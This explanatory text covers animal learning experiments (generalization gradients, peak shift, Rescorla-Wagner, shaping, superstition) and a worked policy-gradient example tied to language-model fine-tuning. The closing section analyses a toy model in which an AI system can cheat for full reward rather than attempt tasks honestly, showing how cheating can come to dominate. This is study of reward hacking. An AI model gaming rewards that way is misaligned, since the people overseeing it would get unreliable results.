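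Gradients develop over a similar number of days when animals do receive discrimination training. Budnik trained twelve pigeons to press a treadle to postpone electric shocks. For half of them, a 1,000 Hz tone meant that shocks were due and white noise meant safety, and for the other half the meanings were reversed. Budnik played other tones during each daily session to track how the gradients developed. The gradient around the danger tone appeared within three days, steepened until about the ninth to twelfth day and then stayed stable. The gradient around the safety tone stopped changing after about nine days. Budnik advises caution in comparing these results with Hearst and Koresko's, because the training was different.

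Unrewarded experience with the *trained* stimulus can also steepen a gradient. In *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS*, pigeons earned grain for fourteen days by pecking at a vertical line. Some then had a long period in which the line brought no grain, just before the usual test with tilted lines. Their gradients were steeper than those of birds that went straight to the test. That period could not have taught them that tilt mattered, so a steeper gradient doesn't always mean that an animal has compared stimuli with different outcomes.

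### When the most-pecked colour is a new one

Hull and Spence's theory predicts that animals that learn to choose between two similar stimuli will afterwards respond most strongly to a stimulus they have never been rewarded for.

Suppose a pigeon earns grain for pecking at light of 550 nanometres and nothing for pecking at light of 570. Suppose also that excitation, the tendency to peck that reward builds up, is 100 at 550 and falls to 90, 65, 35, 15 and 5 at distances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 nanometres. Inhibition peaks at 570, where it exactly cancels excitation, and falls off in the same proportions. Subtracting inhibition from excitation gives the net tendency to peck. The last column repeats the calculation with 560 as the unrewarded colour.

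| Test colour (nanometres) | Excitation from reward at 550 | Net, if 570 is unrewarded | Net, if 560 is unrewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 35 | 32 | 22 |
| 530 | 65 | 55 | 34 |
| 540 | 90 | 67 | 32 |
| 550 | 100 | 58 | 19 |
| 560 | 90 | 32 | 0 |
| 570 | 65 | 0 | below 0 |

When 570 is unrewarded, the peak moves from 550 to 540, because inhibition subtracts 42 at 550, the trained colour, but only 23 at 540. This is called *peak shift*. When 560 is unrewarded, the peak moves further, to 530, and is only half as high.

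Harley Hanson tested this theory on pigeons in 1959. *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970) describes the experiment. Four groups earned grain at 550 nanometres and none at a second colour, which was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nanometres, depending on the group. Hanson then tested the birds with 13 colours. Of the 24 birds, 21 pecked most at a colour below 550 nanometres, on the side away from the unrewarded colour. Their pecking also fell more steeply on the side of the unrewarded colour, as the theory predicted.

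The finer predictions held up less well. Hanson claimed that the shift grew as the two training colours got closer together, but Gray points out that the average gradient peaked at 540 nm in all four groups. A peak can only appear at a colour the researcher tests, so small differences in the shift may have gone unnoticed. The peaks should also have been lower when the training colours were closer, but they weren't. Subtraction can only reduce pecking, whereas pigeons often peck *more* at the rewarded stimulus once another stimulus no longer brings a reward. This effect is called behavioural contrast, and Gray's own birds showed it.

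The subtraction also depends on how widely inhibition spreads, which seems to vary. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* (2016) reports that inhibition around an unrewarded odour was narrower than excitation around a rewarded one, in contrast to Jenkins and Harrison's results with pigeons and tones. Experiments with an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one support the theory better. The inhibition from the two sides should cancel out and leave the peak in place, and *When time matters* (2026) reports no peak shift with this arrangement.

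An unrewarded stimulus does not seem to be enough to produce peak shift. Gray describes an experiment by Herbert Terrace, who first showed pigeons the unrewarded stimulus for only two seconds at a time and then gradually showed it for longer. The birds hardly ever pecked at it, and their gradients showed no peak shift. In other experiments, researchers arranged the rewards so that pigeons pecked at similar rates at the better-rewarded and worse-rewarded stimuli, and again found no shift. When both stimuli were rewarded equally often but the birds pecked at them at different rates, the peak did shift. Peak shift may therefore depend more on the animal learning to hold back from one stimulus than on the lack of reward.

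Peak shift can also be temporary. In another of Terrace's experiments, all four birds showed it after 30 sessions of discrimination training, but only two did after 45 sessions and one after 60. Four birds are too few to establish the exact timing, but the decline suggests that long training can bring the strongest response back to the rewarded stimulus.

Gray tried to reproduce Hanson's result with lines in place of colours. Fifteen pigeons earned grain for pecking at a vertical line and none for pecking at a line tilted by 30, 45 or 60 degrees. They learned the discrimination, but none showed a peak shift. Gray describes three earlier experiments with tilted lines that also failed to find it. One suggested reason was that the birds in those experiments had no initial training with the rewarded line alone, but Gray's birds did have that training. Two other teams found peak shift with tilted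 lines, and another found it in rats with tones, so the effect isn't limited to colour. But Gray doubted that these successes showed how reliable the effect was, because researchers seldom published failures.

### A rule for sharing out credit

In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that explains how cues compete. Each cue has a strength, V, and the animal's prediction of reward is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After each trial, every cue that was present changes by

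ΔV = rate × (reward − summed prediction).

The part in brackets is a prediction error, like the one Schultz and colleagues saw in dopamine cells, but calculated once per trial instead of from moment to moment. Policy-gradient methods use a similar comparison. Since the error depends on the *sum*, what an animal learns about one cue depends on which other cues are present.

For example, an animal gets a reward of 1 when a light, A, and a tone, X, come on together, and nothing when the tone comes on alone. The two kinds of trial alternate, the learning rate is 0.2, and both strengths start at zero.

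On the first rewarded trial, the animal predicts nothing, so the error is 1 and each cue gains 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The tone then comes on alone. The animal predicts 0.2 and gets 0, so the tone loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and falls to 0.16. On the second rewarded trial, the summed prediction is 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36. The error is 0.64, so each cue gains 0.128, which brings the light to 0.328 and the tone to 0.288. Continuing in this way gives:

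| Rewarded trial | Light (A) afterwards | Tone (X) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.328 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.319 |
| 4 | 0.482 | 0.321 |
| 5 | 0.534 | 0.309 |
| 10 | 0.707 | 0.211 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.088 |
| In the long run | 1 | 0 |

The tone gains strength at first because the rule gives credit to every cue present when an unexpected reward arrives. After the first rewarded trial, the tone loses only 0.04 when it comes on alone, then gains 0.128 on the second rewarded trial. But the light keeps everything it gains, so the animal increasingly expects the reward when both cues come on, and each further reward strengthens them less. On the fifth rewarded trial, the tone gains only 0.052, less than the 0.064 it lost when it last came on alone, and from then on it declines. Its rise and fall resemble the transient increases in some of the mice's movements, although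 here the credit goes to signals rather than movements.

Without the unrewarded trials, the tone's strength would never decline. The light and tone would gain strength equally on every trial until their strengths added up to 1, with each at 0.5, and further reward would not change either one.

### Applying the rule to the pigeons

The same reasoning can explain Jenkins and Harrison's flat gradients if the box itself, with its lit key, counts as a cue. Suppose the box has a learning rate of 0.2 and the tone, which pigeons notice less, has a rate of 0.05. If the two always occur together, they share the strength in proportion to their rates, so the box gets 0.8 and the tone 0.2. When a different tone is similar enough to get half of the first tone's strength, the total drops only from 1 to 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the bird pecks nearly as much as before.

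Adding silent trials without grain removes the box's share of the strength, because the box is present on those trials too. Eventually the trained tone has a strength of 1 and the box has none, so the different tone gets only 0.5. The gradient is much steeper, even though the two tones are as similar as before.

Darkness would also let the tone gain more strength, because the box would compete with it less. If the rate for the box falls to 0.05, the box and tone share the strength equally, and the different tone gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This agrees with the steeper gradients that Rudolph and Van Houten found in the dark. The numbers are invented, but they show how the rule can combine the two older views. Strength spreads to similar stimuli automatically, as Hull and Spence proposed, but other cues can hide the effect unless the animal has unrewarded experience. A pigeon or a language model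 that is rewarded in only one setting may give that setting credit that belongs to something else.

Simple reward doesn't narrow the relative gradient under this rule. If all the cues start at zero and always occur together, their strengths grow in fixed proportion. For example, the total for the trained tone might rise from 0.10 to 1, while the total for the different tone rises from 0.09 to 0.9. The absolute difference grows tenfold, which could account for gradients that steepen and then level off, as Hearst's did, but the ratio stays the same.

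The rule also predicts *blocking*, which vom Saal (1967), in *Blocking the Acquisition of Stimulus Control in Operant Discrimination Learning*, defines as reduced learning about one of two cues that vary together, caused by earlier training with the other. If the light alone has already reached a strength of 1 when the tone is added, the summed prediction equals the reward, so the error is zero and the tone gains no strength, even if food follows it every time.

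### Where the rule fails

Some well-established findings contradict the Rescorla–Wagner rule. An animal that hears a tone many times without reward before training is slower to learn that the tone signals food. Under the rule, those early trials should have no effect, since the prediction and the reward are both zero. Animals that have stopped responding because reward was withheld often start again after a rest of a day or more, without any further reward. The rule treats loss of strength as unlearning, so the response should stay gone until reward returns. Finally, a cue that has come to signal the *absence* of food, and so has negative strength, generally keeps that strength when it appears repeatedly alone with no food. Under the rule, its strength should drift back to zero.

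In other theories, an animal's attention to each cue can change, which in effect gives each cue its own variable learning rate. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals come to attend more to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to the rest. In the light-and-tone example, the animal would come to attend to the light and ignore the tone. His theory is close to Lashley and Wade's idea that animals learn which features matter. It can also explain why an animal learns slowly about a familiar tone, since the animal has already stopped attending to it.

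John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed nearly the opposite in 1980. In their theory, an animal attends most to cues whose consequences have recently surprised it, since it still has something to learn about them. In the theory's simplest form, attention to a cue equals the size of the prediction error the last time the cue was present, whether that error was positive or negative. Once a light reliably predicts food, the animal can respond to it out of habit and pay it little attention. If the food then becomes unreliable, attention to the light should rise again. Experimenters have found evidence for both patterns, and some later models combine them, with one kind of attention for cues that predict well and another for cues whose consequences are still uncertain.

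## Rats and pigeons whose responses narrow and widen with reward

The mice earned dopamine for a single movement, but responses also narrow when many versions earn the same reward. In 1951, J. J. Antonitis gave rats food for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot 50 centimetres wide. With training, the rats came to use only one or a few positions. Their pokes spread out again when the food stopped and narrowed once more when it returned.

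The narrowing probably began with small accidents and preferences. A rat that happens to poke near the left end gets food, so it pokes there more often and gets more food there. Poking at other positions would produce food just as well, but the rat seldom tries them, so it is seldom rewarded there.

Psychologists call a period without the usual reward *extinction*. It makes the force, form and position of a response more variable, but it doesn't erase what an animal has learned. In 2001, Allen Neuringer and colleagues put rats in a box with two levers and a key. They rewarded one group for repeating a fixed sequence and another for varying its sequences, and fed a third group regardless of its sequences. Over four sessions without food, all three groups responded less and less. The most common sequences stayed the most common, and the rarest became only slightly more frequent. The rats mostly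 kept doing what had worked and occasionally did something very different.

### A lower chance of reward

During extinction, a rat stops eating, presses less, and goes longer without a reward, and any of these changes could be widening its behaviour. Gharib, Derby and Roberts (2001) found a hint that the rat's expectation of reward matters, in an experiment described by Stahlman, Young and Blaisdell (2010). On 80% of trials, the first bar press after 40 seconds brought a food pellet. The other trials lasted 195 seconds and brought no food. On those trials, the rats varied more in how long they held the bar down once 40 seconds had passed. The researchers proposed that behaviour varies more in form when an animal expects less reward.

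Gharib, Gade and Roberts tested this in 2004 with rats that pressed a bar during one of two signals, a light or a white noise. Each press had a 25% chance of ending the trial. Trials with one signal always ended with food, while trials with the other ended with food only a quarter of the time. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) point out that the two kinds of trial came in random order, so the rats had the same overall supply of food and the same time since their last meal in both. The rats still varied more during the signal that led to food less often, both in how long they held the bar and in how long they waited between presses, though neither affected the food they received.

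Stahlman and Blaisdell (2011) also found that pigeons' pecks varied less when the reward was larger and varied more when it was delayed. Rats looking for hidden food spread their search more widely near a landmark that signalled a low chance of finding it.

*Variation of bar-press duration* (2006) also reports that rats' presses became sharply longer on average when expected food did not come. Some of the extra variation could therefore come from a shift towards longer presses rather than a wider search.

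### Shaping a new response

In *shaping*, trainers use the variation that remains in an animal's behaviour to build a new response, rewarding successive approximations to it. In 1953, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described how to teach a pigeon to peck a particular spot on a wall. An untrained pigeon may never peck there, so a trainer who waited for a peck might have nothing to reward.

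The trainer starts by giving food when the bird turns slightly towards the spot. The bird then turns that way more often, but not always in the same way, and some turns lead into a step towards the spot. The trainer stops rewarding turns alone and waits for a step. After that, the bird has to come closer, then move its head forward, and finally touch the spot with its beak. At each stage, reward makes one movement common, and the variations on that movement include the next one the trainer rewards.

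For example, suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to raise its head high. Its head height is normally distributed, with an average of 20 centimetres and a standard deviation of 3. If the trainer rewards any height above 22 centimetres, about 25% of the bird's movements succeed. Once the average has risen to 22, a criterion of 24 is as easy to meet as 22 was at the start. But if the trainer starts by requiring 26 centimetres, only about 2% of movements succeed, and at 32 centimetres only about one in 30,000 does.

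A trainer who raises the criterion too fast therefore puts the bird into extinction. This can help briefly, because the bird varies its behaviour more and may meet the new requirement by chance. If the bird doesn't, it responds less and may lose the approximation it had already learned, so the trainer has to go back to an easier criterion.

Raising the requirement too slowly is also a problem. If long training at 22 centimetres reduces the standard deviation from 3 centimetres to 1, only about 2% of movements will reach 24 centimetres, down from 25%.

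Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, noticed that the first few food deliveries in a shaping session often just make a bird more active and its behaviour more varied. They suggest that a few seconds of eating followed by nothing works like a very short training period followed by extinction. They also often saw pigeons return to responses from earlier training when the latest one was no longer rewarded. A trainer who raises the criterion for reward can therefore get old behaviour as well as new.

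### Rewarding pigeons for variety

In shaping, the trainer uses variation but doesn't reward it for its own sake. Barry Schwartz doubted that a trainer could reward variation itself. In experiments published in 1980 and 1982, his pigeons earned food by pecking two keys four times each, in any order. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. Each bird came to favour one sequence, usually four pecks on one key followed by four on the other. When Schwartz also required each sequence to differ from the one before, the pigeons earned food on only 36% of trials.

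Suzanne Page and Neuringer showed in 1985 that the rule about four pecks per key was responsible. Only 70 of the 256 possible sequences of eight pecks have four on each key, so a bird that pecked at random would usually break the rule. A computer that chose keys at random earned "food" on 29% of trials, even fewer than the pigeons had. They then dropped the rule and required only that each sequence differ from the last, and their pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials.

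In a further experiment, a sequence had to differ from each of the previous 5, and later from as many as 50. The number of different sequences the birds produced rose as the requirement increased from 5 to 25, and fell slightly at 50.

A bird under such a rule loses food whenever it repeats itself, and losing food can make behaviour more varied. To check whether this explained the result, Page and Neuringer used a *yoked control*, in which each bird got food on the same trials as in one of its own earlier sessions, whatever it pecked. The birds varied significantly less, although they got food just as often and in the same pattern. Several later experiments have confirmed the difference.

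Pigeons could also switch between varying and repeating. Page and Neuringer lit the keys red when food depended on varied sequences, and blue when it depended on one fixed sequence. The birds learned to vary their pecks when the keys were red and repeat the sequence when they were blue, and they reversed this when the researchers swapped the colours.

### Can reward strengthen variability itself?

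In *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant*, Neuringer and Jensen argue that variability is a dimension of behaviour that reward controls, much as it controls a response's force or location. Neuringer has suggested that animals have an internal source of randomness and learn when to use it.

Armando Machado proposed that reward and extinction acting on particular sequences are enough to keep a pigeon's behaviour varied, without reward strengthening variability itself. Suppose a pigeon has just earned food for the sequence left, left, right, right. That sequence becomes stronger, so the bird repeats it. The repeat earns no food, so the sequence weakens and the bird produces another that it hasn't used for a while. That one earns food and becomes stronger in turn. No sequence can stay the strongest for long, so the bird keeps varying its responses.

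The yoked control doesn't rule this out. It matches the number and timing of the unrewarded trials, but not which sequences go unrewarded. A yoked bird can repeat its favourite sequence and still get food, so repeating the sequence doesn't systematically weaken it.

Pigeons also vary their responses when they don't need to for a reward. Galizio, in *Mechanisms Underlying Reinforced Behavioral Variability*, contrasts Neuringer's random process with a 1997 experiment by Machado, in which pigeons earned food for eight-peck sequences with a certain number of switches between the keys. A bird could have earned every reward by repeating one sequence, but the birds produced many. They varied even more when Machado required sequences that they had not used in the last 25 trials, so rewarding switches produced only some of the variety.

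Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, side largely with Machado and a similar theory by Lourenço Barba. They list several ways in which variability behaves unlike other things that reward strengthens:

- Longer gaps between a response and its reward usually slow learning. But in an experiment by Morris, fewer than 32% of pigeons' sequences met the variety requirement when the birds could peck freely, against about 75% when they had to wait two seconds between pecks.
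- A delay before food disrupts a repeated sequence but typically leaves varied responding unchanged.
- Animals usually meet a requirement more accurately as reward gets closer. Under a variety requirement, they repeat themselves more.

Neuringer explains the effect of pauses differently. If an animal varies its responses by choosing at random, remembering its previous choice can only interfere, so a pause that weakens the memory should help it vary. Alcohol's effects also fit this explanation, since alcohol disrupts repeated sequences but has little effect on varied ones.

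All sides accept that animals vary their responses more when food depends on variation. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to follow what happens to each sequence of responses after it does or doesn't bring food. Nergaard and Holth object that most published evidence averages behaviour that has already settled, which can hide those changes.

### Food that comes whatever the bird does

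If one reward strengthens whatever comes before it, an animal might learn a useless response by accident. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner gave hungry pigeons five seconds' access to food at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed a clear habit. One turned anticlockwise around the cage, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads from side to side.

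Skinner proposed that each bird happened to be doing something when the food appeared, and then did it more often. This made the bird more likely to be doing the same thing when food next appeared, which strengthened the habit. He compared the result to the rituals people use to change their luck at cards.

One of Skinner's pigeons, fed once a minute, developed a hop from its right foot to its left. After the food stopped, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped hopping. The hopping resumed when the food returned. But after a second extinction, the bird began walking about the cage instead, and the hop never came back. Skinner took the variety of habits as a sign that they had arisen by accident.

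Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what their pigeons did in each second between deliveries. Four birds got food regardless of their behaviour, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged 8 seconds. Their behaviour became more orderly with training. In the first three sessions, one bird had 19 common sequences of activities between deliveries, and another had 25. By the end, two to five sequences accounted for most of each bird's intervals.

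Soon after eating, the trained birds behaved differently from one another, for example by turning or flapping their wings. As the next delivery approached, all four eventually pecked at the wall around the food opening until the food came.

Accidental pairing does not easily explain this. For the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. They were usually doing this when food arrived, so accidental pairing should have strengthened this behaviour most. But pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between the seventh and eighth sessions, although it had not pecked in any earlier session.

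Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that reward only selects among behaviours, by eliminating those less closely tied to it, and that other processes have to produce the behaviours first. Food makes pigeons peck, for example, so a pigeon that can tell when food is due may peck in anticipation, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated. They accepted that this didn't explain every case.

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) made it more likely that food would reinforce a response by accident. They trained two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave all four food every 15 seconds, whatever the birds did. Both responses declined rapidly, even though each bird began with its trained response at such a high rate that food should often have arrived just after it and kept it going. The birds ended up stepping from side to side along the wall by the food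 hopper, bobbing their heads and bumping the wall with their breasts.

The pigeons hardly pecked at all, which also counts against anticipatory pecking as a general explanation. Timberlake and Lucas think that frequent food brings out parts of the pigeon's natural food-seeking behaviour, and that the surroundings determine which parts. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor, the birds circled it as if foraging on the ground.

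The experimenters also cancelled deliveries when any of four naive birds went near the hopper wall. All four still developed the wall-directed behaviour at first. One kept it up, and another quickly switched to standing nearly still some distance from the hopper. In the other two it declined over several days, and they mostly circled or bobbed their heads towards the middle of the box instead. Pigeons also stand aside and circle under regular feeding.

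Response training in the pecking-and-turning experiment lasted only three days, and pigeons in other experiments have kept pecking a key after food stopped depending on it. Accidental pairing with food may therefore help to maintain a well-practised response, but it seems too weak to turn whatever a pigeon happens to be doing into a lasting habit.

### Fixed noise or expected reward

In a study by Gharib, Gade and Roberts, rats varied their behaviour more under a signal for poorer prospects of reward than under a signal for better ones in the same sessions. This doesn't fit a simple form of exploration in which a learner acts at random on a fixed share of occasions, such as one in ten. Such a learner's behaviour would vary by the same amount whether its prospects were good or bad.

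However, an animal doesn't need a separate control for exploration to behave like this. Suppose a rat has four ways of pressing a bar. It expects food from its usual way and, for lack of experience, nothing from the other three. It chooses each way with a probability proportional to exp(Q/0.25), where Q is the reward it expects:

| Chance of food from the usual way | Share of presses made that way | Effective number of actions |
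|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 48% | 3.6 |

The choice rule is the same in both rows, but the rat varies more in the second because its usual way of responding has a smaller advantage over the others. This explanation holds only while the rat hasn't learned that the other ways are rewarded equally well.

Expected reward can't be the only influence on variety, because Page and Neuringer's pigeons varied their responses less in the yoked condition while getting just as much food. Grunow and Neuringer (2002) required different amounts of variety from four groups of rats, then made food progressively rarer. Rarer food slightly increased variety in the group with the lowest requirement, slightly reduced it in the group with the highest, and left the others unchanged. The requirement had a much larger effect than the rate of reward.

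Animals also try some behaviours more readily than others when they explore. Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons replaced their trained responses with behaviour that pigeons commonly use to find food. A trainer who needs a movement outside that range may wait a long time for it, even when the bird expects very little reward.

Antonitis's rats lost no food by narrowing their responses under reliable reward, because every position gave the same amount. If one neglected position had given twice as much, the rats would have been least likely to discover it while they were still getting food at the positions they already used.

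## A ten-action policy worked by hand

Antonitis's rats settled on a few positions along the slot, and Tang and colleagues' mice at first made some similar movements more often, then dropped them. The basic policy gradient, a learning rule simple enough to work through with a calculator, can produce both patterns. Engineers train language models with more elaborate versions of this rule.

### From scores to probabilities

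The learner keeps a number z(a), its *score* or *logit*, for each action a. A *softmax* policy turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score leaves the policy unchanged. Raising one score by 0.69 doubles that action's probability relative to each of the others.

If the scores change by small amounts δz(a), each probability changes by

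δπ(a) = π(a) × (δz(a) − average δz),

where the average weights each action by its probability. An action can therefore lose probability while its score is going up, if the other scores go up faster.

If we raise the score of a single action a by a small amount ε, the average change in score under the policy is επ(a). Action a therefore gains επ(a)(1 − π(a)) in probability, and every other action b loses επ(a)π(b). Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, point out that the other actions all lose the same fraction of their probability.

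To find the effect on the average reward r̄, multiply each change in probability by that action's reward and add up the results. The total is επ(a)(r(a) − r̄). The part in brackets is the *advantage*, A(a), which is how much better the action's reward is than the policy's average. A policy gradient changes each score in proportion to its effect on average reward, so with learning rate α,

Δz(a) = α π(a) A(a).

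An action's score thus changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. The probability matters because the learner learns only from actions it tries. When it tries action a and gets an advantage of A, it raises that action's score by αA(1 − π(a)) and lowers the score of every other action b by αAπ(b). If A is negative, these changes are reversed. The expected change in a's score, over all the actions the learner might have tried, is απ(a)A(a).

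### Ten equal actions, one of which pays

Suppose there are ten actions, each with probability 0.10. The target, T, earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn nothing, so the average reward is 0.10. T has an advantage of 0.90 and every other action has an advantage of −0.10. Per unit of learning rate, T's score rises by 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 and the other scores fall by 0.01. (With α = 0.1, all the changes would be a tenth as large.)

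One of the nine unrewarded actions, N, is a neighbour of T. If T is a left turn, for example, N might be the same turn with the head slightly lower. So far this similarity has no effect, and N loses 0.001 in probability like the other eight. If every action has its own separate score, rewarding one action does not make similar actions more likely.

Now let T and N also share one parameter, which adds the same amount to both their scores. Its update is the sum of their separate updates, 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08. Adding this to the separate updates raises T's score by 0.17 and N's by 0.07. The average score change across the ten actions is 0.016, so T's probability rises by 0.10 × (0.17 − 0.016) = 0.0154 and N's by 0.10 × (0.07 − 0.016) = 0.0054.

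| Action | Score change, separate parameters | Probability change | Score change, one shared parameter | Probability change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | +0.09 | +0.009 | +0.17 | +0.0154 |
| N | −0.01 | −0.001 | +0.07 | +0.0054 |
| Each of the other eight | −0.01 | −0.001 | −0.01 | −0.0026 |

N becomes more common even though it has never received any reward. A little sharing is enough to cause this. N's probability would still rise at first as long as the shared parameter's learning rate were more than about 16% of that of the other parameters.

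In a neural network, most parameters affect many actions, so some sharing is hard to avoid. Tang and colleagues suggested that similar movements rose together in their mice because of overlapping groups of brain cells, which would work in much the same way.

### The neighbour loses what it gained

Repeating the update in very small steps from the uniform start gives the following course:

| T | N | Each of the other eight |
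|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.085 |
| 0.32 | 0.130 | 0.069 |
| 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.053 |
| 0.60 | 0.106 | 0.037 |
| 0.80 | 0.065 | 0.017 |

N rises by about a third, peaks when T is roughly 0.32, and falls below its starting value once T passes 0.64. This is a transient increase like those in the mice, and the rule stays the same throughout.

In this run, N's probability falls because T's score rises faster throughout, not because the learner lowers N's score. N's score is still rising when its probability peaks, and is still rising slightly when T's probability reaches 0.80. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, N's probability holds steady only if its score rises as much as the average across all actions, weighted by probability. As T becomes more common, its own rise makes up more of that average.

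The withdrawal can be much sharper than this. Take a policy later in training with T at 0.60, N at 0.32 and the other eight at 0.01 each. (N never gets that common in the run above, but it could if T and N had many parameters in common, or if earlier training had favoured both.) The average reward is now 0.60, so T's advantage has shrunk to 0.40 and N's has worsened to −0.60. T's own parameter changes by 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 and N's by 0.32 × −0.60 = −0.192, which leaves 0.048 for the parameter they share. In total, T's score rises by 0.288 and N's falls by 0.144. The average change is about 0.126, and so:

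- T gains 0.60 × (0.288 − 0.126) = 0.097 in probability.
- N loses 0.32 × (0.144 + 0.126) = 0.086.
- The other eight lose about 0.011 between them.

Almost everything T gains comes from N. A little over a third of N's loss comes from the fall in its own score, and the rest from the rise in T's. The shared parameter still pushes N up, but less than before, and no longer enough to offset either effect.

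So the sharing that spreads credit at the start also makes N the strongest competitor to T later. At first, N gains probability from the other eight actions, none of which is better than N. Once those eight have little probability left, T can hardly become more common except by taking probability from N.

### The entropy formula

This policy's entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), falls from 2.303, the maximum for ten actions, to 1.040 at the later point. The effective number of actions, exp(H), falls from 10 to 2.8.

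For small changes in the scores there is a formula for how entropy responds. The probability changes add up to zero, so to first order the change in H is −Σ ln π(a) δπ(a). Putting in the expression for δπ(a) gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) ln π(a) × (δz(a) − average δz),

and the sum on the right is the covariance, under the policy, between an action's log-probability and the change in its score:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, δz).

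Entropy falls when the scores of likely actions rise relative to those of unlikely ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) credits this result to a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues. The result holds whether or not the actions share parameters, because it depends only on the final score changes.

At the uniform start, ln π is the same for every action, so the covariance is zero however the scores change. Entropy starts at its maximum, so a finite step must still lower it, but with a learning rate of 1 the shared-parameter update lowers it by only about 0.002. At the later point, the covariance is 0.098, so entropy falls by about 0.098 per unit of learning rate. T's rise accounts for 0.091 of that.

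Wang and colleagues use the same reasoning to find where the line between likely and unlikely actions lies. If only one score goes up, entropy falls when that action's probability is above exp(−H) and rises when it is below. Since exp(H) is the effective number of actions, the dividing line is simply one divided by that number. At the later point it is 1/2.83, or about 0.35. T, at 0.60, is above the line, while N, at 0.32, is slightly below it, so a reward for N would have made the policy more varied. (A full policy-gradient step also moves the other scores, which shifts the line somewhat.)

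They also show that if every sampled action had the same advantage, the effects on entropy would cancel out on average. Entropy therefore falls because advantage and probability become correlated. Rewarded actions become likely, and further reward then goes mostly to actions that are already likely.

The formula is exact only for tiny steps. Yu and colleagues found that it correctly predicted the direction of entropy change in 95.5% of the intervals between saved versions of their language models. However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak correlations in training that did not use the plain gradient steps the derivation assumes.

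### Two actions that pay the same

The example so far has had one right answer. When there are several, the probability factor in the update has a less desirable effect. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, studied this effect in July 2026 with a toy model of three actions, two of which earned the same reward while the third earned less.

Suppose the earlier model, working out 15% of 80, multiplies by 0.15 on 20% of attempts, takes a tenth and adds half as much again on 10%, and gets the answer wrong on the other 70%. Both correct methods earn a reward of 1, so both have an advantage of 0.70. But the score for multiplying rises by 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, while the score for the other method rises by only 0.07. Multiplying was twice as likely as the other method and is now more than twice as likely. At the next step, the difference between the two updates is larger still.

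If training takes very small steps, the model multiplies on about 75% of attempts and uses the other method on about 15% by the time wrong answers have dropped to 10%. The ratio between the two methods has risen from 2 to 5, although they are equally good. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic and proves that, with exact updates, the ratio keeps growing as long as any worse action remains. The growth slows as failures disappear, because the advantage of both methods shrinks towards zero.

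This could be part of why Antonitis's rats came to poke at a narrower range of positions. A rat in that box could also groom or sniff the walls, which earned no reward, so poking at any position was better than average. Under a policy gradient, the positions it already used most would then have gained the most probability. If every possible action had been rewarded equally, none would have had an advantage, and the policy gradient would not have changed their probabilities.

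If the two good actions start out equally likely, exact updates keep them equally likely. A real learner samples its actions, so whichever good action it happens to sample more in the first few steps gets ahead. Geodesic simulated many runs from this even start, and they ended with very different mixtures of the two actions. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the spread, because many samples, each with a small effect, add up to something close to the exact update.

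The effect also depends on the update rule. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares the softmax policy gradient with a rule from evolutionary game theory that changes an action's probability, rather than its score, by probability times advantage. Under that rule, two equally rewarded actions grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays the same. The softmax gradient in effect multiplies by the probability a second time.

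### A worse action in the lead

An action that starts out common enough can also stay more common than one with a higher reward. Geodesic's example is an AI system that can complete 80% of its tasks honestly, and can also cheat in a way that always gets full reward. An honest attempt therefore gets an average reward of 0.8, compared with 1 for cheating.

Suppose the system makes a competent honest attempt 30% of the time, which earns 0.8, and cheats 5% of the time, which earns 1. The rest of the time it does something useless that earns nothing. The average reward is 0.29, so cheating has the larger advantage, 0.71 against 0.51. But the update is the probability multiplied by the advantage, which is 0.30 × 0.51 = 0.153 for honest attempts and 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036 for cheating, so the lead of honest attempts over cheating grows.

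This lasts as long as there are useless attempts to replace. When useless attempts are down to 1%, with honest attempts at 94% and cheating still at 5%, the average reward is 0.802. An honest attempt now gets slightly less than the average reward, so its score starts to fall while the score for cheating keeps rising. Geodesic notes that in this model exact updates always converge to the highest-reward action if training runs long enough.

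The training time needed depends heavily on how rare the higher-reward action has become. With only honest work and cheating left, cheating takes about 62 units of training to go from 5% to 50%, where a unit is one step at a learning rate of 1 or ten steps at 0.1. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 2,500 units, and a run that stopped well before then would look as if it had settled on honest work.

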